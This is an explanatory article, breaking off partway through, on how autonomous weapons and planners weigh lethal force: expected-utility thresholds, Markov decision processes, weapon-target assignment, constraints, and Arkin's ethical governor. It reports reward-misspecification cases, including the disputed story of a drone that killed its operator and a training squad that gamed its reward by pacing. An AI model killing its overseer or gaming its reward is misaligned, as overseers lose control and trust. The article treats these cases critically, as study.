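# Cost-benefit reasoning about lethal force by autonomous systems

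## What does it mean to decide on killing by weighing costs and benefits?

Cost-benefit reasoning about lethal force means deciding whether to kill by comparing the expected gains of killing with the expected losses. Military commanders already reason this way as part of deciding on any attack that endangers civilians, because the law of war requires it. Software can also make the comparison by scoring each available action and picking the one with the highest score. On an armed machine, those actions can include killing.

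Suppose an army at war keeps ammunition in a depot a few kilometers behind the front line. At night, an armed sentry system guards the depot with cameras, a loudspeaker, and a gun, all connected to a computer. A person comes out of the dark and walks toward the fence with something under one arm. It may be a saboteur carrying an explosive charge or a farmer looking for a lost animal. The system can keep watching, play a warning, or shoot. Waiting gives the cameras a better view but lets a saboteur get closer to the ammunition and the soldiers asleep beside it. A warning would probably turn a farmer back, but it would also prompt a saboteur to hurry. Shooting would stop a saboteur but kill an innocent farmer, and the bullets might hit the houses across the road.

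The planner is the part of the system that compares options, such as waiting, warning, disabling or using force meant or likely to kill, and picks one. Moving from any of the others to the last is called lethal escalation, and the planner needs some rule for when to do it.

### The efficiency threshold

The simplest such rule is the efficiency threshold, which permits killing whenever its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost, however slightly, and sets no other condition. In probability theory, an expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If an action's gains are positive numbers and its losses are negative ones, this sum is the action's expected utility.

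The threshold test needs a baseline. If the baseline is doing nothing, a shot can pass even though a warning would have protected the depot just as well. If the baseline is the best non-lethal alternative, the shot passes only if it does better than both waiting and warning, so the test gives the same answer as a planner that picks the option with the highest score. The second baseline is easier to defend because the first allows unnecessary killings.

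A little algebra brings out what the rule implies. Leave the warning aside and compare shooting with waiting. Let *p* be the probability that the person is an attacker, *D* the loss that a shot prevents if they are, *L* the cost of killing them if they are not, and *H* the expected harm to bystanders from the shot. Assume that the designers put no cost on an attacker's death. Shooting beats waiting when

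*pD* > (1 − *p*)*L* + *H*, which is the same as *p* > (*L* + *H*) / (*L* + *D*).

The fraction on the right is the minimum confidence the planner needs before it fires. It rises with the harm to bystanders and falls as the contents of the depot become more valuable. As *D* grows, the required confidence approaches zero.

None of these quantities has to be money, and a planner that maximizes utility need not be selfish. Utility measures how well an outcome serves whatever aims the designers wrote down. They can give the farmer's life any weight, even more than the lives of their own soldiers, and they can count the saboteur's life too. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) quotes the textbook version of this idea from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an artificial agent does the right thing, as "defined by the objective that we provide to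 the agent". Wood and colleagues worry that the phrase "right thing" will confuse ethical discussion. The sentry example supports their worry, because a planner that shoots the farmer may have done the right thing by its objective. Giving the farmer's life more weight would make that outcome rarer, but the planner would still be following the efficiency threshold.

### Three questions inside one score

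People who have to decide whether to shoot someone usually face three separate questions, and the inequality above folds them together.

May anyone kill this person at all? A saboteur may have become liable to be killed, meaning that he has lost his right not to be killed through his own conduct. The farmer has done nothing to lose that right, and the amount of ammunition in the depot doesn't change that.

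Another question is how much harm to other people is acceptable, in this case to the families across the road, whom nobody suspects of anything. The answer is an amount, or at least a comparison, while the question about the person at the fence has a yes-or-no answer.

A standard of evidence is needed to settle how sure one must be before firing. It might be the same for every person who approaches, or stricter for someone whose hands are visible and empty.

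In the score, the farmer's innocence appears only as *L*, which a large enough *D* outweighs. The risk to the families appears as *H*, in the same units, so a better chance of saving the depot can justify putting them at more risk. The effect of doubt, which appears as *p*, is probably the most surprising. Weak evidence lowers the expected benefit of shooting but doesn't rule the shot out, so high stakes can make up for weak evidence. The rule therefore permits shooting a person who is almost certainly the farmer if there is enough ammunition behind the fence.

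There are still real arguments for merging the questions. A guard watching a fence at night can't be certain who is there, so a rule that demanded certainty would forbid every shot, and most people think high stakes can justify acting on weaker evidence. A score also makes explicit how much weight each cost and benefit gets, so people can inspect the weights and object beforehand, which they can't do with a frightened guard's judgment in the moment. But under the efficiency threshold, no level of doubt and no fact about the person can rule out killing if the expected benefits are large enough.

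### How the law divides the questions

The law of war has such stopping points because it spreads the decision over several rules. Distinction allows attacks only on fighters, military objects, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. It settles whether the person at the fence is a lawful target before anyone considers what a shot would gain. Military necessity allows only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires, and it does not excuse a breach of the other rules. Proportionality forbids an attack if the incidental harm, meaning the expected harm to civilians who are not targeted, would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Precautions in attack require attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, keep harm to civilians low, and warn them of the danger. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) traces distinction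 and precautions to Articles 48 and 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty on the conduct of hostilities.

Proportionality resembles the efficiency threshold but is much narrower. It governs harm to the families across the road and never permits anyone to aim at a civilian. If the officers at the depot were almost certain that the figure was the farmer, the shot would be unlawful however much ammunition was at stake. The efficiency threshold would still permit it at some value of *D*, as long as there was any chance that the figure was a saboteur.

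A separate rule, the duty to verify, covers doubt about a target. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that this duty applies to the specific person or object under attack and cannot be met for a whole category. Even if everyone agrees that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, that doesn't settle whether the vehicle on the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. For the depot, this means that officers can decide in advance what an attacker looks like and how close a match the system needs, but not whether a particular person is an attacker, so the final check is left to the system if it selects its own targets.

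### Who selects the target

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is close to the US military's definition. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, defines the term to cover any weapon that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" after someone activates it. The 2012 version used "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new text drops "human" but still defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

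A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets and attacks for people to decide on. Such systems date from the 1970s, according to Wood and colleagues, and one of their uses is to generate, evaluate and rank alternative courses of action. The depot's planner could do the same arithmetic in a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon system. It is part of an autonomous weapon system if it is connected to the gun, but it is decision support if it lists "shoot" above "warn" on a screen in the guardroom and leaves the decision to the duty officer.

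The duty officer's role has a vocabulary of its own, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out most clearly:

| Arrangement | Who starts an attack | The depot sentry |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person selects or approves each target | The gun stays silent until the officer approves the shot |
| Human on the loop | The system, while a person watches and can stop it | The gun fires unless the officer halts it |
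| Human out of the loop | The system, with no person supervising | The gun fires while the officer is elsewhere |

The US definition of an autonomous weapon system covers both lower rows, so a sentry still counts as autonomous if a person can stop it.

The boundaries are less firm than the table suggests. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) places a sentry gun out of the loop even though a commander can switch it off, because once the gun is on, it selects and engages targets alone, far faster than a person can monitor and react. The same entry uses "semi-autonomous" for systems with a human on the loop, while the Congressional Research Service uses the word for systems with a human in it. How much control a human has also depends as much on policy as on engineering. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), the Altius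 drone from the American company Anduril can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final call on each attack.

Autonomy and cost-benefit scoring are also separate properties. Once laid, a landmine selects and attacks its victim without further human action, but it doesn't compare costs and benefits. The Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles over an area looking for enemy radars, comes closer to judgment. As Sari describes it in the Lieber Institute article, it compares each signal with a stored library of hostile radars, dives when the match is good enough, and breaks off if the radar stops emitting. None of these steps involves weighing the radar's value against the harm to people living nearby. An objection to autonomous weapons is therefore not necessarily an objection to the efficiency threshold, and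 a decision-support system can follow the threshold without being a weapon.

States and scholars still dispute what counts as an autonomous weapon system. Lundgren and Wood sort the definitions into two groups. The "standard" view, shared by the US military, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch, requires only that the weapon can select and engage targets by itself. It is broad enough to include missile interceptors and landmines that have existed for decades. A "demanding" view adds requirements. Britain's defense ministry once required that an autonomous system be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard require an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to pursue a goal, and they allow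 that it may also change its own rules.

Lundgren and Wood object that weapons meeting Taddeo and Blanchard's definition would be too unpredictable to use lawfully, so accepting the definition would already decide the debate. This objection seems too strong, because the definition doesn't require a weapon to change its own rules, and any program with a memory changes its internal states. Their other objection, that such definitions leave out many weapons that everyone else is arguing about, is harder to answer. The broad reading suits the depot case better, because under it the sentry is autonomous regardless of how sophisticated its planner is.

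On September 4, 2026, a group of governmental experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN arms treaty, adopted a characterization of lethal autonomous weapon systems by consensus, as its chair reported in a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text resembles the US definition but adds that the system can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood find this wording too broad as well, since falling debris from an intercepted missile can kill. There was no such consensus on a treaty. In November, Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

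### The dispute

Hardly anyone in this debate rejects weighing costs and benefits altogether, since proportionality requires it. People disagree about whether weighing is enough, or whether some killings are wrong however large the benefit. They also disagree about whether a machine may do the weighing in cases where a person may.

Diplomats have argued mostly about the weapons themselves. In the United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate sees no convincing case for new restrictions, expects autonomous weapons to bring large advantages, and would let each state choose its own form of human control. Austria's delegate insists that humans always remain in control and wants a binding protocol. The ICRC (2026) recommends prohibiting autonomous weapon systems designed or used to target humans directly. That prohibition would cover the depot sentry if it fired without a person's approval, whatever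 rule its planner followed.

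## How can a planning system represent killing as one option among others?

An armed sentry's planner can compare killing with watching or warning only if engineers put all three into the same mathematical form. They usually use a Markov decision process, which models a sequence of decisions with uncertain outcomes. It came out of operations research in the 1950s. *Operational Research* (2023), an overview of that field, lists missile-defense interceptors and medical evacuation among the military problems that analysts now study with it.

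### States, actions and rewards

Corbett (2026) lists the model's five parts in *AGAMOTTO*, a paper on a US Army prototype that drafts attack plans for small units. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as "someone is forty meters from the fence and the loudspeaker has not played a warning". An action is anything the system can do next. Transition probabilities give the chance of each state that could follow. For example, after a warning, the person may leave, stand still or run at the fence. A reward is a number that the designers attach to what happens, positive for gains and negative for losses. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces rewards more the further in the future they are.

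A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total of rewards, *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ and so on, and it can find it by working backward. If *v*(*s*) stands for the best total available from state *s*, then

*v*(*s*) = max over *a* of [*R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′)],

where the sum runs over all the states *s*′ that might come next. This is the Bellman equation. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the situations it leads to. Waiting can therefore have a high value even though it achieves nothing at once, because it may lead to a state in which the system has better information.

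"Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything that should affect the decision. If the designers want the sentry to treat a person who ignored a warning differently from one who never heard it, the state has to record whether the warning played.

This definition does not distinguish killing from other options. People usually think of force as a series of escalating levels, and political scientists have built scales that rank them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a test of language models in crisis scenarios, draws on a scale that runs from no militarized action through threat, display and use of force to war. Experts can disagree about the order of the levels. That scale puts a nuclear alert below a conventional clash, while the benchmark does not claim that a conventional attack is less escalatory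 than a nuclear threat.

A Markov decision process lists the available actions without requiring the planner to take them in order of escalating force, so the planner can go straight from watching to shooting if shooting has the higher value. Designers who want it to escalate step by step can make shooting unavailable until a warning has played, but this places a hard constraint on the planner instead of changing the value it assigns to shooting.

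### Working out the sentry's choice

Suppose the person at the depot fence has a 0.3 chance of being an attacker and that a successful attack has a cost of 100. The units are arbitrary because only the ratios between costs affect the choice. This example uses costs instead of rewards because they are easier to follow here, so the planner picks the option with the lowest total cost.

If the sentry waits, any attacker gets through, so the expected cost is 0.3 × 100 = 30. A warning costs 5 in delay and leaves an attacker a 20% chance of success, so its expected cost is 5 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 11. A lethal shot always stops an attacker and costs 1 whoever the person is. If the person is a bystander, which has probability 0.7, the shot also costs *W*, the weight that the designers put on killing a bystander. *W* plays the same role as *L* in the earlier inequality. The expected cost of killing is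 therefore 1 + 0.7*W*.

The planner chooses killing over warning when 1 + 0.7*W* is less than 11, which means *W* is below about 14.3. It therefore shoots a person who is probably innocent unless the designers value that person's life at more than about a seventh of the loss from an attack.

Now suppose a warning would force the guards to delay an urgent convoy, which raises the cost of delay to 50. Warning then costs 56 and waiting still costs 30, so waiting becomes the best non-lethal option. Killing costs less than waiting when *W* is below about 41.4.

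| | Delay costs 5 | Delay costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 30 | 30 |
| Warn | 11 | 56 |
| Kill | 1 + 0.7*W* | 1 + 0.7*W* |
| Killing wins if *W* is below | 14.3 | 41.4 |

The evidence about the person is the same in both columns. If the designers set *W* at 20, the sentry would warn strangers on a quiet night and shoot them when a convoy is about to leave. Leaving an option out has the same effect as giving it a high penalty. Without a loudspeaker, the sentry could only wait or shoot, and the limit on *W* would again be 41.4.

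These sums assign no cost to the attacker's own death. If it cost *A*, killing would cost 1 + 0.3*A* + 0.7*W*. Giving the two deaths equal cost would lower the limit on *W* from 14.3 to 10 in the first column. If *A* were above about 33.3, the planner would always warn, even if a bystander's death cost nothing. Setting *A* to zero is therefore a moral judgment that affects what the planner does, and it is open to moral objections. The sums also leave out the families across the road. With *A* still at zero, an expected harm to them of 2 would lower the limit on *W* to about 11.4.

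So far the sentry has had to choose only once, but in a full Markov decision process it can look again before choosing. Suppose that a second look with the cameras correctly identifies nine in ten attackers and nine in ten bystanders, and that *W* is 10. Shooting at once then has an expected cost of 8, which is lower than that of warning. If the second look points to an attacker, the probability that the person is one rises from 0.3 to about 0.79, and shooting is the best option. If it points to a bystander, that probability falls below 0.05, and waiting is best. Averaged over both results, the expected cost of looking first is about 4, before counting the delay. The planner should therefore look first whenever the delay adds less than about 4 to the expected cost. Doing so cuts the chance of killing an innocent person from 70% to 7%.

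Strictly speaking, this is a partially observable Markov decision process, because the system has only a probability for each possible state. Dillenburger (2012) built a "look-look-shoot" model of this type in *Minimization of Collateral Damage in Airdrops and Airstrikes*, a US Air Force dissertation. The model covers ground troops in fast-moving situations where observers are unsure whether the people in front of them are enemies. Dillenburger used it to study how better intelligence and different weights affect the decision to shoot.

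### How sure must the planner be?

Some designers may prefer to state how certain the system must be before it fires, without pricing each outcome. The two approaches are mathematically equivalent, since the earlier inequality for the depot already turned costs into a minimum confidence. In its general form, *B* is the benefit of attacking someone who really is an attacker, and *C* is the cost of attacking someone who is not, each measured against the alternative to attacking. The planner should attack when

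*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If *C* is nine times *B*, the planner needs to be 90% certain. If *C* equals *B*, 50% is enough.

Doctors know this formula as the threshold model. It gives the probability of disease above which treatment does more good than harm. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits the model to Pauker and Kassirer, who wrote the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *H* stands for harm and corresponds to *C* in the formula above.

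The sentry's threshold for shooting depends on the alternative. If the person is an attacker, a warning costs 25 and a shot costs 1, so shooting saves 24. If the person is a bystander, a warning costs 5 and a shot costs 1 + *W*, so shooting loses *W* − 4. The threshold is therefore (*W* − 4)/(*W* + 20). A *W* of 14.3 gives a threshold of 30%, which matches the earlier result. For a threshold of 90%, the designers would have to set *W* at 220, more than twice the cost of a successful attack. If the sentry had no loudspeaker, its alternative would be to wait, which lets every attacker through, and the same *W* of 220 would give a threshold of only 69%.

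A designer who requires 90% certainty before the system kills has assigned a value to an innocent life, even if no one calculates it. If that value is fixed, the required certainty can still change with the stakes. Only a hard limit on the planner would keep the requirement at 90% as the stakes rise.

Medical experience suggests some caution about the formula. The threshold model assumes that no further test is available, and the second look with the cameras shows how much that assumption matters. The model also assumes that the probability and the costs are independent. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that doctors count the same harm twice if they define a disease by the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. A military designer could make a similar mistake by multiplying the damage a person could do by a "threat score" that already reflects that damage. In medicine, the patient who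 might suffer from needless treatment is also the one who might benefit, so Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how the patient weighs the two. At the fence, the farmer would suffer from a mistaken shot, but the army would get the benefit of a correct one.

### Assigning weapons to targets

The sentry has one gun and one possible target. Air-defense commanders may have hundreds of each, and a different calculation matches them up. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, give the basic version of this weapon-target assignment problem, which is to choose the assignments that

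minimize Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ.

Vⱼ is the value of target *j*, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon *i* destroys it. The exponent xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon *i* fires at target *j* and 0 otherwise. Anything to the power of 0 is 1, so weapons that fire elsewhere leave the product unchanged. The product over all weapons is the target's chance of surviving, and the sum over all targets is the total target value expected to survive.

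A planner has two weapons, each with a 50% chance of destroying whatever it fires at, and two targets worth 10 and 6. Firing both weapons at the first target leaves 10 × 0.25 + 6 = 8.5 in expected surviving target value. Firing one at each leaves 5 + 3 = 8, so the best plan splits them. If the second target were worth only 4, the totals would be 6.5 and 7, and the best plan would fire both weapons at the first.

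The formula has no term for bystanders, so its answer is the same whether the second target is over open water or over a housing estate. Counting civilians requires an added term, such as Σ hᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, where hᵢⱼ is the expected harm to civilians from firing weapon *i* at target *j*, on the same scale as target value. With targets worth 10 and 6, both weapons would be assigned to the first target if the expected harm at the second were above 0.5.

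The basic problem also has no option to hold fire, because one of its constraints assigns every weapon to exactly one target. Both omissions are easier to understand in air defense, where the targets are incoming missiles, drones and aircraft, and a launcher that doesn't fire may let one through. They would be much harder to defend if someone reused the formula for targets in a town.

*Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) adds to the objective a cost for every weapon fired but still has no term for bystanders. Bogdanowicz, Tolano and Patel added one in *Effect-based weapon-target assignment with minimised collateral damage* (2016). Their algorithm minimizes both collateral damage and overkill, meaning destruction beyond the desired effect. They found that the reduction in collateral damage decisively outweighed the increase in overkill, though by how much presumably depends on the weight given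 to collateral damage.

Dillenburger's work on planned airstrikes treats destroying the target and limiting the risk to the surroundings as separate aims. It traces the Pareto frontier, the set of aimpoints where a planner cannot lower that risk without also lowering the chance of destroying the target. Somebody still has to choose a point on the frontier, but they can see the trade-off they are making.

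When targets keep arriving, Pytlak and colleagues describe the assignment of weapons to targets as a Markov decision process. The state consists of the surviving targets and the remaining weapons, and the action is the next round of assignments. A large raid has too many possible states to solve exactly, because *N* targets have 2ᴺ combinations of survival and destruction, or more than 10³⁰ for 100 targets. Pytlak and colleagues instead plan a limited period ahead and replan as the situation changes.

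### Where the price of a life hides

In the sentry example, anyone can look up *W* and object to it. Planners that learn their behavior may contain no such number, although their choices still imply one.

**Rewards.** Corbett's prototype uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions in a simulation and learns to favor those that earn more reward. For a mission to destroy an enemy squad, Corbett set a reward of 0.45 for each enemy soldier killed and −0.50 for each friendly soldier lost. Wiping out the enemy squad adds another 5, and losing one's own squad subtracts 5. Killing an enemy, which carried no penalty in the sentry example, adds to the score here. With ten soldiers on each side, a plan that loses nine of its own soldiers and kills all ten enemies nets 5 points from these rewards and penalties, while a plan that avoids the fight nets 0.

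The reward table has no entry for civilians, although the training ground is a digital copy of a mock village at an army training center in California. The simulated forces are all soldiers. The learning software receives its own coordinates and those of its objective, so even with a penalty for harming civilians, it would have had no data on where they were. The system is an early prototype that drafts plans for a human leader, and Corbett says it does not yet produce good ones.

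One of the training runs shows how a minor reward can outweigh the entries for kills and deaths. The squad averaged 8.2 points per episode over the second half of training without killing a single enemy. Corbett attributes this to the software settling too early on routes that were good only by comparison with similar ones. The reward table suggests a further cause. Without any kills, the only positive reward is 0.002 for each decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy, which can add up to 10 points over an episode of 5,000 steps. The reward for 250 steps forward offsets the penalty for one soldier's death. The squad loses only 0.0008 for a step away, so it gains points even by pacing back and forth.

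*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) describes an air-strike planner with a more balanced score. The score gives a weight of 0.40 to the share of target value destroyed, 0.35 to the share of crewed aircraft that survive, and smaller weights to exposure to enemy defenses, expendable aircraft lost, fuel and timing. It gives no weight to civilians. Standing down is one of the options and scores about 0.34. In a mission with four crewed aircraft, losing one lowers the score by 0.0875, as much as failing to destroy about 22% of the target value. This equivalence follows from the weights, which Bagci and colleagues call "a modeling choice".

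Bagci and colleagues also wanted the aircraft to keep a fuel reserve and stay out of closed airspace, but they left both requirements out of the score. A planner trained on the score alone violated one of these requirements, or a limit on aircraft losses, in 44% of its test missions.

Leaving an outcome out of the score "implicitly expresses indifference" to it, according to earlier research quoted in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021). In 2023, US Air Force Colonel Tucker Hamilton told a conference a story about a drone, rewarded only for destroying missile sites, that killed the operator who kept calling off its strikes. Hamilton later called the story a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied having run any such simulation, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023).

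Knox and colleagues also offer a way to calculate the weight a reward function implicitly gives to a crash. They compare leaving a self-driving car parked with a gamble between a completed trip and a crash, and find the crash risk at which the two score the same. They were able to test nine published reward functions. Seven gave a higher score to a trip that ended in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked. Even under the strictest, driving scored better than staying parked until the crash rate reached 2,000 times that of a drunk American teenager. These functions came from research projects, not cars on sale, but it seems unlikely that anyone involved would have defended those weights. All eight teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the software learned to drive acceptably.

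Engineers can run the same test on the sentry by raising the probability of an attacker until the planner switches from warning to shooting. If it switches at 0.5, *W* must be 28, a little over a quarter of the cost of a successful attack.

Even a penalty that designers choose deliberately can be coded incorrectly. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes a robot whose programmers entered harm to people as a large negative number. Nallur warns that a small change to the code, even a typing error, could completely reverse the robot's priorities.

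Some software learns without a reward table. Corbett proposes imitation learning as a remedy for the poor results, though the prototype does not yet use it. The software would copy a squad leader's existing plan, and one version would reproduce the leader's behavior without inferring the goals behind it. If the leader's plan has the squad shooting down an inhabited street, the software would expose the residents to the same risk, and an engineer could not tell from the code how much weight it gives their lives.

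**Classifier cut-offs.** The sentry's planner also needs the probability *p*, which would normally come from a classifier, a program that sorts camera images into categories. If the classifier passes on only a label, someone has to set the cut-off above which that label is "attacker". By the certainty formula, the cut-off implies how bad a missed attacker is relative to a mislabeled farmer. An engineer who wants the fewest errors is in effect choosing 0.5, which treats the two errors as equally bad. A cut-off of 0.2 makes one missed attacker as bad as four mislabeled farmers. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, a study of heart patients, uses the same conversion, (1 − *p*)/*p*. *Decision curve analysis revisited*, on the statistics of such cut-offs, describes the underlying weighing of harms as "typically subjective", since it varies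 between clinicians and between patients.

A bare label can also cancel the weight, *W*, that the designers gave to an innocent life. If the planner treats "attacker" as certain, *p* becomes 1 and the cost of killing becomes 1 + 0 × *W*. The cut-off alone then determines whether the sentry shoots, however high *W* is.

**Discounting.** Corbett's discount factor is 0.99, so a reward loses 1% of its weight for each decision that comes before it. After 100 decisions it keeps 37% of its weight, and after 500 less than 1%. A soldier's death 500 decisions ahead therefore counts for about 0.003 points now, less than the squad earns for its next two steps toward the enemy. Knox and colleagues found that nearly all the driving projects discounted future rewards because doing so helps the software learn, although the usual view is that the true objective should not discount in tasks with a definite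 end. On an armed system, discounting would tend to favor shooting, because the benefit of stopping an attacker is immediate, while some of the people a strike harms die days later, from their wounds or because the strike cut the power to a hospital.

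## Can limits on killing be built into a machine as fixed rules?

Designers who do not want the planner to decide every case by the efficiency threshold can give it rules that no benefit outweighs. At the depot, such a rule might forbid shooting anyone who is probably a farmer.

### Four ways to write the limit

Let *C* be a plan's expected loss to the mission, and *R* its expected harm to innocent people. Designers can combine the two in several ways.

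| Design | What the planner does | What the designers set |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Minimizes *C* + λ*R* | The price of harm, λ |
| Cap | Minimizes *C* among plans with *R* no higher than δ | The limit, δ |
| Strict ranking | Minimizes *R*, and uses *C* only to break ties | The order of priorities |
| Removed action | Leaves shooting off the list of options until certain conditions hold | The conditions |

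A penalty is equivalent to the efficiency threshold, since a large enough saving in *C* can outweigh any amount of harm. The other designs are constraints. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, compare penalties, caps and strict rankings on a route-planning problem with a danger zone between the start and the target. The penalty produces a short route through part of the zone, while the strict ranking produces a longer route that avoids it. A cap can produce either route, depending on δ, and a cap of zero produces the longer one.

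### The price inside a cap

Engineers usually write caps as a constrained Markov decision process, which is the model from the previous section with one or more running counts of harm added. The expected total of each count must stay below a limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) explains the standard way to solve it. The software gives each kind of harm a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, subtracts the weighted harm from the reward, and solves the resulting problem without caps. If the solution breaks a cap, the software raises that weight and tries again. If the expected total is below the cap, it lowers the weight.

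A planner with a cap therefore ends up maximizing a score that includes a penalty, and the software works out the size of the penalty itself. *CLAUSE* (2025), a paper on question-answering software with limits on delay and computing effort, states the general result that, under standard conditions, the size of the penalty (the multiplier) equals the gain in value from relaxing the cap by one unit.

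In the earlier sentry example, a warning cost 11, while a shot had a 0.7 chance of killing a bystander and cost 1 before counting that death. Suppose the officers replace the weight *W* with a cap of 0.07 expected innocent deaths per stranger, and the sentry has no chance of a second look. The lowest-cost way to meet the cap is to shoot one stranger in ten, picked at random, and warn the rest. Allowing one more expected death would reduce the other costs by 10/0.7, or about 14.3, which is also the value of *W* at which the original sentry switched from shooting to warning. On the night of the urgent convoy, the same cap gives a figure of about 41.4.

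A penalty gives each death a fixed weight, so the machine accepts more deaths when the stakes are higher. A cap limits the number of deaths however high the stakes are. This is better for people near the fence, because the presence of a convoy no longer makes the sentry more likely to shoot them. But a cap still implicitly gives each death a weight, which rises with the stakes and so changes from night to night. The officers who set the cap at 0.07 may not have realized they were setting that weight.

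Random shooting can arise beyond this example. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy under caps may have to be random, because a mixture of actions can hit a limit exactly even if no single action does. Few people would accept a gun that shoots strangers at random. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, exclude random policies from their planner, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. Without random policies, the sentry would have to warn everyone until the cap reached 0.7, and then it could shoot everyone.

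A cap on an expected total also limits only the average. At 0.07 deaths per stranger, a hundred strangers could mean seven deaths. Engineers can instead require a limit to hold at every step, as they do for the force a robot arm may exert. Kushwaha and colleagues describe one way to encode such a rule, in which any violation leads to a permanent failure state with a heavy penalty. Even a hard rule encoded this way holds only as long as nothing else in the score outweighs the penalty.

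### When every action carries some risk

A strict ranking never trades safety against other goals. Shakerinava and colleagues base theirs on an assumption they call "Safety First", under which any added probability of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. They show that no single-number score can represent such preferences, so a designer cannot imitate them by choosing a very large *W*. Unlike caps, strict rankings never require a planner to act at random.

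The sentry's behavior then depends on what its designers rank first. If they rank not killing an innocent person first, the sentry would never fire, even at someone lighting a fuse. No camera is completely certain, so shooting always carries some risk of killing an innocent person, while waiting and warning carry none. If the designers also count the sleeping soldiers whom a saboteur might kill, every option carries some risk. The sentry would choose the option with the lowest risk, even if the difference were one in a billion, and would consider harm to the mission only in an exact tie. If the designers instead banned every option that carried any risk, even standing still would break the rule. Shakerinava and colleagues recommend strict rankings only where objectives cannot be traded off, and accept that such cases may be uncommon in practice.

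Absolute moral rules are hard to apply to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that if killing an innocent person is always wrong, it is unclear what to say about an action with a minuscule risk of doing so. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that a defender of absolute rules has only three answers, all of them bad. The rule could apply to any risk, which would forbid nearly everything, or only when the outcome is certain, which it never is, or above some threshold, such as a 10% chance that a shot will kill an innocent person.

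A threshold can permit each of two actions but not both together. If two people approach the fence and each has a 9% chance of being innocent, the rule allows either shot, yet the chance that at least one of them is innocent is about 17%. Adding up risks over time does not solve this, because a sentry that fired yesterday would need stronger evidence to fire today, and if a thousand sentries ran the same software, each might have to count the others' shots.

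The rule could instead limit the risk to each individual, but Huemer offers a counterexample to this too. Suppose a soldier can end a war, saving many more lives than he takes, by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent. He could also end it by firing a nuclear missile at one of ten cities picked at random, each with a million civilians. A 10% limit would forbid the shooting but allow the missile, because each civilian has only a 10% chance of being in the targeted city.

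Huemer concludes that moral reasons should have large but finite weights, multiplied by the probability that they apply. For a planner, this means returning to a penalty. His argument is strong against absolute bans but weaker against a threshold for each shot, because criminal courts use such a standard even though, over many trials, they will convict some innocent people. The exact figure is arbitrary, and a separate limit on harm to others would still be needed to rule out the missile. But unlike any finite penalty, the threshold forbids shooting a person who is 95% likely to be the farmer, no matter what is in the depot.

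Rules can also leave a planner with no permitted action. Kolker and colleagues note that earlier planners that maximize reward subject to a moral principle may find no solution. Their planner considers every possible outcome of each action and checks whether a different action would foreseeably have made a moral violation less likely. It then picks the action with the lowest probability of that kind of regret. They tested it on whether a diabetic who has lost his insulin may steal a neighbor's. An armed system has the simpler fallback of holding fire, though that can also lead to deaths.

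### The ethical governor

The best-known design that removes the lethal option is the "ethical governor", which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his laboratory at Georgia Tech built in 2009 with US Army funding. It is named after the device that kept steam engines within safe limits, and it sits between the part of a robot that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. Once a person has authorized lethal force for the mission, the governor puts every proposed attack through the same sequence of steps.

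1. **Certainty.** The sensors assign the target a class, such as "combatant", and a degree of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold set before the mission, the governor blocks the attack, and the robot may move to get a better view.
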